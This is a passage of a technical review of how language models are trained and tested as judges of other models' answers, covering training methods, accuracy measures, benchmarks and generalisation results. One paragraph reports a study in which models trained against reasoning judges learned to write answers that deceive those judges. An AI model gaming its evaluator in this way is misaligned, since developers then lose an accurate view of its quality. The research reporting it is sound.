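# Fine-tuned language models as judges: writing criteria, checking with code, and the limits of automated evaluation

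## How a language model is trained and tested as a judge

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write answers that are hard to mark. Two good replies to a request for a condolence letter or a travel plan may have hardly a phrase in common, so they can't be checked against an answer key as an arithmetic test can. One way for developers to find out which of two models replies better is to have another language model mark the replies. A language model that scores or compares the answers of language models is called a *judge*.

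The older ways of marking open-ended answers have known defects. Human marking is slow and expensive. Formulas such as ROUGE, which counts the words an answer shares with a reference text, cost almost nothing but can easily miss what the answer means. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) gives an example in which a band has released two albums and the question is how many it would have made with two more. One reply was "4". Another broke off after "Rosslyn Mountain Boys produced". The reference answer was a full sentence that began with those words, so one version of ROUGE gave the fragment 0.30 and the correct reply 0.00. The JudgeLM model gave the fragment 1 out of 10 and the correct reply 10.

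Besides evaluating finished models, judges can be used to supply the reward signal while a model is being trained and to check the several answers a model has drafted to one question (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*). When a judge supplies the reward, its mistakes become part of what the model learns.

### What goes in and what comes out

A judge receives an instruction and one or more answers to it. The developer may add a *rubric*, which is a list of criteria for judging answers to that instruction, or a reference answer. The judge then writes an *analysis*, its reasoning about the answers, and a *verdict*, which is a score or a choice. For a comparison of two answers, Singh and colleagues write this as

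$$(Q, R_1, R_2) \rightarrow (C, \hat{V})$$

where $Q$ is the question, $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the answers, $C$ is the analysis and $\hat{V}$ the verdict. The analysis is optional.

A language model generates text from left to right, so it matters whether a judge writes its reasons before or after its score. Prometheus, a judge built by Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), writes its feedback first and then a score from 1 to 5. JudgeLM writes two scores first and then its reasons, so a user in a hurry can skip the reasons. But reasons written after a score cannot have influenced it, and readers should not treat them as an account of how the judge reached that score.

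*LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), defines three formats for judging. *Pointwise* judging scores one answer alone, *pairwise* judging chooses the better of two answers, and *listwise* judging ranks a whole set. Pairwise judging is the most common and suits small differences that are hard to express as a number, but the comparisons multiply quickly as answers are added. Comparing every pair among ten answers takes 45 judgments, whereas pointwise scoring takes ten.

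The survey warns against relying on conversions between formats, such as scoring two answers separately and declaring the higher score the winner. A judge's good performance in one format is weak evidence that it will perform well in another. An answer with a score of 5 can lose a direct comparison to an answer with a 4, and a judge may rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

### Why people train judges, and how

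The simplest judge is a *prompted judge*, a general model instructed to evaluate text. In 2023 this was usually GPT-4, which OpenAI sold as an online service. Kim and colleagues estimated that using it to evaluate four model variants in four sizes on 1,000 test items could cost over 2,000 dollars. OpenAI could also change the model at any time, so researchers could not be sure of repeating an experiment, and they had to send every text they evaluated to an outside company.

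A *fine-tuned judge* is usually a small model with downloadable parameters, trained further on examples of judging. Such judges were promoted for their low cost, reproducibility and privacy. The early ones were JudgeLM, Prometheus, PandaLM (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023, *PandaLM*) and Auto-J (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024, *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*). The smallest JudgeLM could judge 5,000 pairs in three minutes on eight graphics processors. These judges rivalled GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 on test sets that resembled their own training data, but Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, found them well behind GPT-4 on other material.

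All four judges learned by *supervised fine-tuning*. The developer collects instructions and answers, has a stronger "teacher" model write a judgment of each answer, and trains the smaller model to reproduce the teacher's text token by token. Training lowers the loss $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the judging input, $y$ is the teacher's output, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the smaller model assigns to $y$ given $x$.

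The obvious trouble is that teachers make mistakes, and the early projects dealt with this in quite different ways:

- Wang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge the pairs for PandaLM in both orders and threw out those on which the verdict changed, which left 300,000 samples. This removes unstable judgments. It leaves in every error that GPT-3.5 made consistently.
- For Auto-J, Li and colleagues started from pairs that people had already labelled and discarded GPT-4's judgment wherever it contradicted the human label. That catches consistent errors too, but human labels are scarce, and the pairwise training set came to only 3,436 samples.
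- Kim and colleagues turned the problem round. They gave GPT-4 a score and had it write an answer deserving that score, with feedback to match, 20,000 times for each score from 1 to 5. The label is then the score that GPT-4 had orders to write for, which need not be the score the answer deserves.

JudgeLM and Auto-J trained their judges on each pair of answers twice, once in each order, with the verdict changed to match, to make the judges less likely to favour an answer because of its position.

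A judge trained by imitation sees only examples of what to write. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024) argues that this is not enough, because much of the wording of a correct judgment also appears in incorrect ones, and a model can learn the wording without learning what made the judgment correct. It instead uses *direct preference optimization*, or DPO. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced this method, which trains a model on pairs of a better and a worse output, with a simple loss and no reinforcement learning.

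For a judge it goes as follows. The developer samples several judgments of the same input (eight, in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*) and sorts them by whether the verdict matches a known label. A judgment that names no winner counts as wrong. Each training example then joins a correct judgment $y^+$ to an incorrect one $y^-$. *FairJudge* (2026) gives the quantity that training pushes up:

$$p = \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid q)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid q)}\Big]\Big)$$

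Here $q$ is the judging input, $\pi$ is the judge in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model (normally a copy of the judge before this training), $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss is $-\log p$. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero, $p$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Singh and colleagues chose, widening the gap in log-probability between the correct and the incorrect judgment by 10 raises $p$ to 0.73 and lowers the loss to 0.31. Because the loss measures the judge's probabilities relative to the frozen model's, it also discourages the judge from drifting far from its starting point.

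Developers vary the training method. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* adds the imitation loss on correct judgments to the DPO loss. *FairJudge* uses the teacher's judgment as $y^+$ and one from the current judge or a weaker one as $y^-$, so it assumes the teacher's judgment is better instead of relying on a known label.

Reinforcement learning, as Singh and colleagues outline it, requires only judging inputs and the correct verdict for each, not the teacher's analyses. The judge in training writes its own analysis and verdict, a program compares the verdict with the correct one, and training makes outputs with a matching verdict more likely. The judge can therefore learn to reason in ways that no teacher showed it.

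Comparing a judgment with the label tests only the verdict, not the analysis. This problem also affects imitation and DPO when developers sort judgments by verdict. A pairwise verdict has two possible values, so a random guess is right half the time. A judgment with a muddled analysis can therefore reach the correct verdict by chance and pass the filter or earn the full reward. A judge trained to give correct verdicts may well write sound analyses, but the training did not test for them.

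### Measuring a judge

*Meta-evaluation* means testing a judge by comparing its verdicts with trusted labels. The main complication for pairwise judges is position bias. Many judges tend to favour whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. Testers therefore present each pair twice, with the answers swapped, and calculate three measures from the results.

Take 100 pairs. Suppose a judge picks the right answer in both orders on 60 pairs, in only one order on 25, and in neither on 15. It has given 200 verdicts, of which 60 × 2 + 25 = 145 are right, so its *average accuracy* is 72.5%. It picked the same answer both times on the 60 pairs it got right and on the 15 it got wrong, so its *position agreement* is 75%. Its *consistent accuracy*, the share of pairs it got right in both orders, is 60%. Some crude judges make useful comparisons:

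| Judge | Average accuracy | Position agreement | Consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge in the example | 72.5% | 75% | 60% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Always picks the first answer | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Always picks the worse answer | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Position agreement alone does not indicate quality, as the last row shows. Chance level for consistent accuracy is 25%, not 50%, which is easy to forget when comparing papers that report different measures.

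If the judge has to choose one of the two answers, consistent accuracy equals average accuracy minus half the share of pairs on which the verdict flipped. The choice of measure can change which judge looks best. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, tried several ways of prompting GPT-4 to judge difficult pairs. Average accuracy was highest, at 82.8%, when GPT-4 first wrote its own criteria and reference answer; position agreement was 88.2%. When it instead judged in both orders and then reconciled the two analyses, average accuracy was 80.3% and position agreement was 96.8%. The formula gives consistent accuracies of 76.9% for the first method and 78.7% for the second, so the second ranks higher on that measure.

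Pointwise judges score one response at a time, so we can't test them by swapping the order of two responses. Kim and colleagues instead measured the correlation between a judge's scores and human markers' scores, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Prometheus reached 0.897 and GPT-4 reached 0.882.

### The test sets and their labels

Zeng and colleagues built the LLMBar test set to identify judges that favor polished answers over ones that follow the instruction. In each of its 419 pairs of answers, one follows the instruction and the other does not. A hundred pairs come from existing collections, and the other 319 are adversarial, meaning that the wrong answer is made to look better. For the largest adversarial group, the researchers found a similar but different instruction for each original. They then paired a weaker model's answer to the original with a stronger source's answer to the similar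 instruction, so that the wrong answer is well written but does not do what the original instruction asked.

They next ran four ChatGPT-based judges on the candidate pairs in both orders and dropped every pair on which most of the eight verdicts were right. This filtering made LLMBar deliberately hard, especially for ChatGPT, so a low score on it is not an estimate of how often a judge errs in ordinary use. They checked all the pairs by hand, and two experts who judged a sample of 80 agreed on 94%.

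*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduces IFEval, which tests models that answer prompts rather than models that judge answers. Its 541 prompts contain 25 types of *verifiable constraints*, requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words, no commas, a set closing phrase, or output in JSON (a standard data format). Zhou and colleagues published the checking code with the prompts. IFEval is useful for work on judges because this code labels answers without relying on anyone's opinion of them.

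Checking with code can still give the wrong result. The *strict* check runs on the unedited answer, and it fails an email that ends with the required phrase in bold, because the asterisks that mark the bold break the match. The *loose* check tries eight versions of the answer, removing the asterisks, the first line and the last line in every combination, and passes the answer if any version passes. The email then passes, but so can an answer that is over its word limit, if removing the first line makes it short enough. In 2023 GPT-4 met every constraint in 76.9% of prompts on the strict check and 79.3% on the loose one, a difference of 2.4 percentage points.

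*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest of these test sets, with 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties (questions with several correct answers). It was designed for reward models, which typically give an answer only a numerical score for use in training, but researchers also use it to test judges. In five of the domains, each prompt has one correct answer and three incorrect ones, so random guessing scores 25%. In the ties domain, which has questions such as naming a colour of the rainbow, a model scores well if it rates every correct answer above every incorrect one and does not favour one correct answer too strongly. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so the 102 ties prompts count as much as the 495 focus prompts.

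Some papers use only part of the benchmark. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out ties, shuffles the four answers and has the judge pick the best, so its score is not comparable with the official six-domain average.

Judges were weak at precise instruction following when the benchmark appeared. The model with the best overall score got 98.4% on focus but 66.3% on precise instructions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model used as a prompted judge, got 89.8% on mathematics but 61.9% on precise instructions. These models date from 2025, and the precise instructions domain has only 160 prompts. Still, its prompts contain constraints, such as avoiding the letter "u", that a few lines of code can check without error.

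The trusted labels come from several sources, some more reliable than others. Human judgment is the usual gold standard, as *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) notes, but people often disagree about which answer they prefer. Zeng and colleagues cite agreement rates of 66% and 63% for two well-known collections of human preferences, where chance would give 50%. One remedy is to keep only the clear cases. For PandaLM's test set, Wang and colleagues had three people label each of 2,500 pairs, then removed those with serious disagreement, which left about 1,000. The remaining labels are reliable, but the test no longer covers the cases that divided people.

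Where answer keys exist, they avoid the problem. Singh and colleagues took mathematics and multiple-choice questions with known answers and sampled 20 replies per question from each model. They paired a correct reply with an incorrect one from the same model, so that a judge could not pick the correct reply by recognising a model's style. Questions that a model always got right or always got wrong produced no pairs, so the set leans towards questions of medium difficulty.

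For the mathematics labels in RewardBench 2, the researchers took a majority vote among sampled answers and then checked each label by hand. They used code to determine the labels for precise instructions. For factuality, they used two language models that had to agree on whether an answer was accurate, and spot-checked the results. If both models made the same mistake, a judge that also made it would be marked correct.

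## How fine-tuned judges perform on instructions and answers they were not trained on

Developers mostly want a judge for material that nobody has labelled, so high accuracy on a test set built like the training set is weak evidence that a judge is useful. In 2024, Huang and colleagues ran the four early fine-tuned judges on one another's test sets, using the released models and changing each judge's prompt only as much as the new task required.

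### Four judges on each other's tests

| Judge | JudgeLM's pairs | PandaLM's pairs | Auto-J's pairs | Prometheus's single answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.398 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.417 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.614 |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | 0.864 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 72.6% | 64.4% | 42.7% | 0.636 |
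| GPT-4, prompted | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.742 |

The first three columns show how often the verdict matched the label. The last shows the correlation between the judge's scores and the labels.

Performance dropped most when the evaluation format changed. Prometheus was trained to score one answer at a time, and on that task its scores had a correlation of 0.864 with the labels, compared with 0.742 for GPT-4. When it had to choose between two answers, it matched the label on only 24.6% of JudgeLM's pairs, compared with 84.2% for GPT-4. That is worse than guessing, so poor judgment of quality can't fully explain the result. Huang and colleagues then had Prometheus score the two answers separately and counted the one with the higher score as the winner. This raised its accuracy to 54.2%, closing about half of the gap to GPT-4.

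New instructions in a familiar format hurt performance much less. Auto-J beat PandaLM on PandaLM's test without having trained on PandaLM's data, although Auto-J is also the larger model. Comparisons with GPT-4 also need care, because GPT-4 produced the labels for the JudgeLM and Prometheus tests. On the other two test sets, which people labelled, GPT-4 led Auto-J by less than four points.

The judges did far worse on LLMBar, the test set of pairs in which a polished answer often ignores the instruction. The four judges scored between 53% and 70% on its ordinary pairs, compared with 93.5% for GPT-4. They scored between 17% and 47% on the four adversarial groups, compared with 64% to 77% for GPT-4. Random guessing would score 50%, so the fine-tuned judges systematically preferred the polished wrong answer. Because LLMBar is deliberately hard, these results are better evidence of the direction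 of the judges' bias than of how often they err.

Huang and colleagues also tested the judges on single aspects of quality, such as invented facts or toxic language, comparing a prompt that named the aspect with each judge's original general prompt. Naming the aspect mostly made little difference. On questions about invented facts, Auto-J got 58.3% with the specific prompt and 59.6% with the general one, while GPT-4 got 72.5%. Prometheus, which Kim and colleagues had built to apply custom criteria, got 47.9% and 48.9% respectively.

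In one large exception, which the paper's discussion doesn't mention, the specific prompt raised Auto-J from 71.8% to 86.9% when the task was to pick the safer of two answers. Auto-J had evidently kept some ability to follow a changed prompt.

Other standard prompting techniques failed. When prompted to reason before giving a verdict, JudgeLM and PandaLM still answered in their trained output format. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt cut JudgeLM's accuracy on its own test from 82.4% to 68.6%.

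### Are fine-tuned judges just classifiers?

Huang and colleagues went further, arguing from these results that fine-tuning had turned each judge into a *task-specific classifier*, a model that sorts one kind of input into one set of labels and has lost the general abilities of the original language model.

They supported this with a second experiment, in which they trained three models on each judge's training data: Vicuna-7B, a chat model from 2023, which wrote its verdict as text; the same Vicuna with a new output layer that produces only a label or a score; and DeBERTa, a text classifier about twenty times smaller. On JudgeLM's test, DeBERTa reached 81.3%, against 82.4% for JudgeLM itself. The three models also gave similar verdicts. On Prometheus's test, their scores correlated between 0.95 and 0.98 with one another but only about 0.63 with GPT-4's.

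The two Vicuna models' scores correlated 0.83 and 0.85 with the labels, and 0.96 with each other. If their errors had been unrelated, their scores would have correlated only about 0.70 with each other (0.83 × 0.85). The models therefore made largely the same mistakes, presumably because they had learned the same cues from the same data.

If a larger and a smaller model are equally accurate on a test, the test doesn't require the larger model's additional abilities. The larger model may still have those abilities, and the two may fail in different places on unfamiliar material. Finding out requires comparing classifiers with text-writing judges away from their training data. Huang and colleagues did this only on LLMBar, where DeBERTa, a classifier, scored 42.4% in one adversarial group and the released text-writing judges scored between 17.4% and 26.1%. On Auto-J's test, DeBERTa scored lower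 than the text-writing Vicuna, 31.7% against 47.6%, possibly because many of those inputs are longer than DeBERTa can read.

JudgeLM is also a poor choice for testing whether written reasoning matters, because it writes its scores before its reasons and so works much like a classifier.

The same first author later published a better comparison. Huang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Think-J*, trained classifiers and text-writing judges from the same base models on the same preference data, then tested them on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. The two figures in each cell are for two different training sets:

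| Training method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 79.7%, 83.9% | 79.0%, 77.3% |
| Imitation of correct analyses | 72.2%, 74.8% | 79.7%, 79.8% |
| Think-J | 81.1%, 84.1% | 82.0%, 85.3% |

Think-J first trains a judge on 707 examples of good analyses, then uses either reinforcement learning or a variant of DPO. The table reports whichever did better, which slightly overstates the method's performance. Even so, the judge that writes analyses matched or beat the classifier every time, whereas on Llama the judge trained only by imitation did much worse than the classifier. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues split one of the training sets by quality. Classifiers trained on the poorer half did worse than random guessing, while Think-J stayed fairly stable. This suggests that the early judges behaved like classifiers more because of how people trained them than because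 fine-tuning necessarily has that effect.

Even judges trained by imitation may retain useful information that isn't visible in their verdicts. *VERA* (2026) studies a judge made by training Qwen3-8B on JudgeLM's data, and finds patterns in its internal activations that distinguish correct verdicts from incorrect ones. The same patterns, applied unchanged to five unseen judging tasks, ranked a correct verdict above an incorrect one 68% of the time on average, where chance is 50%.

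Even a weak signal like this can help a developer decide which verdicts to double-check. In a 2024 study, Huang and colleagues did this with a simpler measure of confidence, which compares the spread of the judge's word probabilities with the spread of its base model's. Sending the least confident half of the cases to GPT-4 raised JudgeLM's average over four test sets from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to GPT-4's 78.9%. Sending a random half would have given about 74.3%.

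### Newer models and new questions

Even when the input format stays the same, a judge can encounter unfamiliar material because people ask new questions and new models answer them. Singh and colleagues separated these two effects by treating each judging input as one question drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{Q}$ and two answers drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{R}$.

The mathematics questions came from DeepScaleR, a set of olympiad-style problems, and the multiple-choice questions came from MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 fields. A weak and a strong group of models wrote the answers. On DeepScaleR, the weak group, which included Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2-7B, solved 17% to 26% of the problems at the first attempt. The strong group, which included Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B, solved 42% to 50%. The weak group represents the models that exist when a developer trains a judge, and the strong group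 represents models released later.

Singh and colleagues then fine-tuned three base models as judges with three recipes: imitation, DPO, and both together. Let $\text{Acc}_e(J_t)$ be the consistent accuracy, on answers of strength $e$, of a judge trained on answers of strength $t$. The main measures are

$$\text{FutureProof} = \text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{weak}})$$

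$$\text{RefreshAdvantage} = \text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{strong}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}})$$

$$\text{QuestionGen}_t = \text{Acc}_{t,\text{unseen}}(J_t) - \text{Acc}_{t,\text{seen}}(J_t)$$

FutureProof is the change in an old judge's accuracy when it moves from old models' answers to new ones. RefreshAdvantage is the gain from retraining on the new answers. QuestionGen compares questions that were absent from training with questions that were present, using fresh answers in both cases. These are the results on DeepScaleR in percentage points, calculated from the paper's raw accuracies, with QuestionGen for judges trained and tested on strong answers:

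| Base model | Training | FutureProof | RefreshAdvantage | QuestionGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | −3.0 | | −0.7 |
| | imitation | −4.2 | 0.3 | −4.2 |
| | DPO | −5.5 | 7.0 | −2.8 |
| | both | −3.2 | 4.0 | −5.9 |
| Ministral-8B | none | −4.7 | | +0.4 |
| | imitation | −4.0 | 2.0 | +0.6 |
| | DPO | −1.6 | 4.3 | −5.5 |
| | both | −3.5 | 7.6 | −6.4 |
| Mistral-24B | none | −2.7 | | +0.3 |
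| | imitation | −0.9 | 1.1 | −2.4 |
| | DPO | −3.2 | 4.4 | −9.4 |
| | both | −6.2 | 5.9 | −10.2 |

FutureProof is negative in all nine trained settings, and Singh and colleagues conclude that current judges don't generalise reliably to stronger models. But the untrained models also lost accuracy on the stronger models' answers. The trained judge lost more than its untrained base model in five of the nine settings and less in the other four. Much of the drop that FutureProof measures probably occurs because stronger models' answers are harder to judge.

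RefreshAdvantage doesn't have this problem, because both judges face the same test. It is positive in every setting, though with 2,500 test pairs a difference of a point or so could easily be chance. Imitation alone gained at most 2.0 points, and the recipes with DPO gained between 4.0 and 7.6. (The paper's text credits the 7.6 to Mistral-24B with DPO, but the raw accuracies put it at Ministral-8B with both methods.)

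A judge with out-of-date training is still far better than an untrained one. On strong models' answers to unseen questions, Mistral-24B scored 38.0% without training, 65.4% after DPO on weak models' answers and 69.7% after DPO on strong models' answers. Training on the weak models' answers therefore gave more than four-fifths of the improvement that training on the strong models' answers did. Judges trained on strong models' answers also did about as well on weak models' answers as judges trained on those, scoring between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher. A developer who retrains a judge on newer, stronger models' answers can therefore usually stop using the old version.

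Nearly every trained judge did worse on unseen questions than on questions from its training data. The gap reached 10.2 points for Mistral-24B, the most accurate judge. The untrained models scored about the same on both sets, so the gap must come from training. Each training pair includes a correct solution, so the judges may have memorized the answers to those questions. If so, the score on unseen questions is a judge's real accuracy, and a test that reuses training questions overstates it.

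The pattern on MMLU-Pro was the same but weaker. For the two base models tested, FutureProof ranged from −0.1 to −1.8 points and RefreshAdvantage from 1.3 to 4.4. Both datasets have one correct answer per question, so the results may not apply to open-ended instructions, where one answer can be better than another in some respects and worse in others.

### Do the written analyses help?

Another model might be able to use a judge's analysis to improve an answer, even where the judge's verdicts are unreliable. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, as part of a benchmark called JETTS. The benchmark covers ten fine-tuned judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters and eight models that write answers, across mathematics, programming and instruction following.

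Six of the judges can write a critique of a single answer. In the refinement test, a model first answers a question, then receives the judge's score and critique and revises its answer, up to nine times. The judge finally picks the best version. Zhou and colleagues compared the result with two simpler procedures: keeping the model's first answer, and having the same judge pick the best of ten independent answers. They scored each judge by

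$$\delta = \min\left(\frac{p_{\text{refined}}}{p_{\text{picked}}}, \frac{p_{\text{refined}}}{p_{\text{first}}}\right)$$

where each $p$ is the average quality of the answers that the procedure produces. A value above 1 means that refinement beats both alternatives.

No judge reached 1 overall. The overall values ranged from 0.941 to 0.996, and the largest losses, up to about 10%, were in instruction following. The measure is strict because it takes the smaller of two ratios, so a critique that made no difference would tend to score slightly below 1. Still, refinement did not clearly beat both alternatives on any dataset.

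Zhou and colleagues read more than a hundred refinements to find out why. Some judges gave a high score to an answer with a real mistake because it was easy to follow, so nothing prompted the model to correct it. Others criticized minor points of style in correct answers, and the revision sometimes made a correct answer wrong. The problem also lies partly in the models that wrote the answers, since most of them revised only a few times whatever the critique. Two later judges are meant to base their analysis on something more definite. ARJudge writes questions to suit each instruction, and TIR-Judge learns when to run code.

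JETTS also tests judges on unfamiliar input. The judges had trained on complete answers, but here they had to choose among partial ones, line by line, while a model was still writing. On a scale where 0 means no improvement on the model's default answer and 1 means always finding the best available answer, the best judge, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.138. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained to assess individual steps in mathematics, scored 0.195. Unfamiliarity may not be the main cause of the judges' low scores, though. When Zhou and colleagues completed each partial answer before showing it to the judge, mathematics results improved for seven judges and got slightly worse for three, while in programming as many judges improved as got worse.

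Judge training can also make a model worse at judging some kinds of answers. When picking among ten complete answers, fine-tuned judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters beat an ordinary prompted Llama-3.1-8B by a clear margin in instruction following and a moderate one in mathematics, but several did worse than it in programming.

### Does reinforcement learning produce judges that generalise better?

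One could reasonably object that the 2024 findings concern judges trained by imitation, and that judges trained with reinforcement learning may generalize better.

The most direct test comes from judges of images. Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained judges to answer yes-or-no questions about one image, such as whether it is unsafe. They then tested the judges on choosing between two images, a format absent from training. The scores are macro-F1, which resembles accuracy but gives each class equal weight:

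| Judge | Unsafe images, one at a time | Safer of two images | Better match to a text, of two images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 72.8 | 73.1 | 59.4 |
| Imitation | 89.5 | 49.4 | 55.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.2 | 82.2 | 60.6 |

The judge trained by imitation was better than the one trained by reinforcement learning at judging unsafe images in the familiar format. In the new format it was much worse, scoring below even the untrained model. Prometheus failed in the same way in 2024, but the judge trained by reinforcement learning did not. Reinforcement learning helped much less with matching images to text, where it improved on the untrained model by only 1.2 points. The judge trained by reinforcement learning also reasons in writing before its verdict, while the imitation judge apparently learned to produce only the label, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the training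 method from the effect of written reasoning.

For text, the evidence suggests that the design of the reward matters more than the switch to reinforcement learning. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, trained judges on Prometheus's data, then tested them on Prometheus's own test set and on three others. The usual reward is 1 for the correct score and 0 for any other, so when the correct score is 5, a judge that gives a 4 earns no more than one that gives a 1. REAL instead takes the judge's probability for each possible score $k$ and computes the expected score

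$$\hat{y} = \sum_k k \cdot \pi(k \mid x, c)$$

where $x$ is the input and $c$ is the analysis the judge has just written. The main part of the reward is $-(\hat{y} - y^*)^2$, where $y^*$ is the correct score, so near misses cost less than bad ones.

With Mistral-7B as the base model, correlations with the labels (multiplied by 100) were as follows:

| Training | Prometheus's test | FLASK | Vicuna Bench | MT-Bench |
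|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, with a score-aware loss | 93.9 | 50.7 | 56.2 | 52.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, usual reward | 93.7 | 51.6 | 58.0 | 52.9 |
| REAL | 93.2 | 56.0 | 63.3 | 59.3 |

The usual reward added about one point on the three unfamiliar test sets, and REAL added between five and seven. With Qwen3-8B, the usual reward lowered the MT-Bench result from 55.8 to 49.5. All of REAL's gain was on unfamiliar material, so a developer who looked only at the familiar test would have missed it. There is still a large gap between the score of 93 on the familiar test and about 60 on the unfamiliar ones, though noisier labels in those three sets may explain some of it.

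Training a judge by reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that it works across benchmarks. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on four benchmarks. JudgeLRM-7B, trained by reinforcement learning, scored 55.8% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Qwen2.5-7B, a general model of the same size with no judge training, scored 57.7%. Skywork-Critic-70B, trained by imitation, scored 90.5% on RewardBench but 65.8% on JudgeBench.

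Qian and colleagues did much better with their own 14-billion-parameter judge. They first trained it to imitate written discussions among several judging models, then used reinforcement learning with separate rewards for the verdict and the quality of the discussion. It scored 74.5% on JudgeBench and 91.3% on RewardBench, and its training data did not overlap with either test. Their main comparison does not include the base model, Qwen3-14B, so it is unclear how much the judge training contributed to these scores.

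The omission matters because small general models have become good judges. In *SLMJury* (2026), Phi-4, an open model with 14 billion parameters, matched the reference verdicts almost 90% of the time across eight benchmarks without any judge training. In 2024 the alternative to a fine-tuned judge was GPT-4, which had cost and privacy problems, but now it may be a prompted model that runs on the developer's own machine. Such models also have trouble with unfamiliar domains. The gap in accuracy between mathematics and general questions ranged from under 10% to nearly 40%, depending on the model family.

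The hardest unfamiliar answers for a judge may come from a model trained against it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares judges that reason at length with judges that don't, using each to supply the reward for training another model. A stronger "gold-standard" judge then scored the trained models' answers. Models trained with reasoning judges scored well, provided the judges had learned from the gold-standard judge's reasoning as well as its verdicts. But those models got their high scores by learning to write answers that deceive judges. The same tricks also worked on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark, and exposed weaknesses in judges as strong as GPT-4.1.

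## A judge that writes its own questions and its own code

The early fine-tuned judges handled new standards of quality poorly, partly because of how they were trained. For Auto-J, Li and colleagues sorted instructions into 58 scenarios, such as planning, and wrote 332 criteria for them by hand. GPT-4 was given the relevant criteria when it compared the training pairs. When Li and colleagues also put the criteria into Auto-J's input, the trained model often paraphrased them, so they removed the criteria and had Auto-J learn them from GPT-4's judgments. As a result, Auto-J was not trained to apply criteria that a user supplies, or to write new ones for an instruction that fits no scenario well.

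*Learning to Align Multi-Faceted Evaluation* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents ARJudge, a judge that writes criteria for each instruction. It also writes Python code to check requirements such as word counts, which language models often get wrong when they only read the text. ARJudge consists of two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open general model with 7 billion parameters. One copy, the *Analyzer*, is fine-tuned to write the criteria, the analyses and the code. The other, the *Refiner*, reads the Analyzer's output and gives the verdict. Xu and colleagues did not fine-tune the Refiner because they wanted to keep some of the general judging ability that fine-tuned judges seem to lose.

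### Building the training data

Xu and colleagues made about 25,000 training samples from the instructions and human-labelled answer pairs used to build Auto-J. Of these, 7,700 were for writing questions, 11,000 for analysing answers in words and 6,000 for analysing them with code.

GPT-4o wrote three questions for each instruction, each about one thing a good answer should do. One instruction was to write a polite, professional email requesting a deputy chairperson's signature on an attached approval letter. The questions were whether the email makes that request politely, whether it mentions the attached letter and gives the necessary details, and whether it offers help with any questions about the letter. The instruction doesn't call for an offer of help. GPT-4o was given three answers from strong models when it wrote the questions, and may have turned something those models often do into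 a requirement.

For the analyses in words, Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the instruction, its questions and two answers. GPT-4o compared the answers on each question and then named the better one. Xu and colleagues discarded every analysis whose verdict contradicted the human label, as Li and colleagues had done for Auto-J.

Checking with code required different instructions, because people seldom ask for things a program can check. Xu and colleagues gave a language model the types of verifiable constraint used in IFEval, Zhou and colleagues' instruction-following test, and had it write eight constraints to suit each instruction. They added one to three of these, picked at random, to the instruction and collected a question for each added constraint.

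Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Xu and colleagues chose for its programming skill, then wrote a Python function to answer each question. Its prompt included the question and three sample answers from a mix of strong and weak models. The function takes one answer and prints its result along with the intermediate figures, which help the judge compare two answers that both break a rule. If the limit is 300 words, answers of 310 and 900 words both fail, but the counts show which came closer.

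### Filtering the code

The Analyzer learns to write wrong functions if its training data contains them, so Xu and colleagues ran each function on the three sample answers and then on three more, and dropped any that failed on either set. This removes code that crashes or that works only on the answers Claude was shown.

They called the other filter *reverse validation*. It takes two steps:

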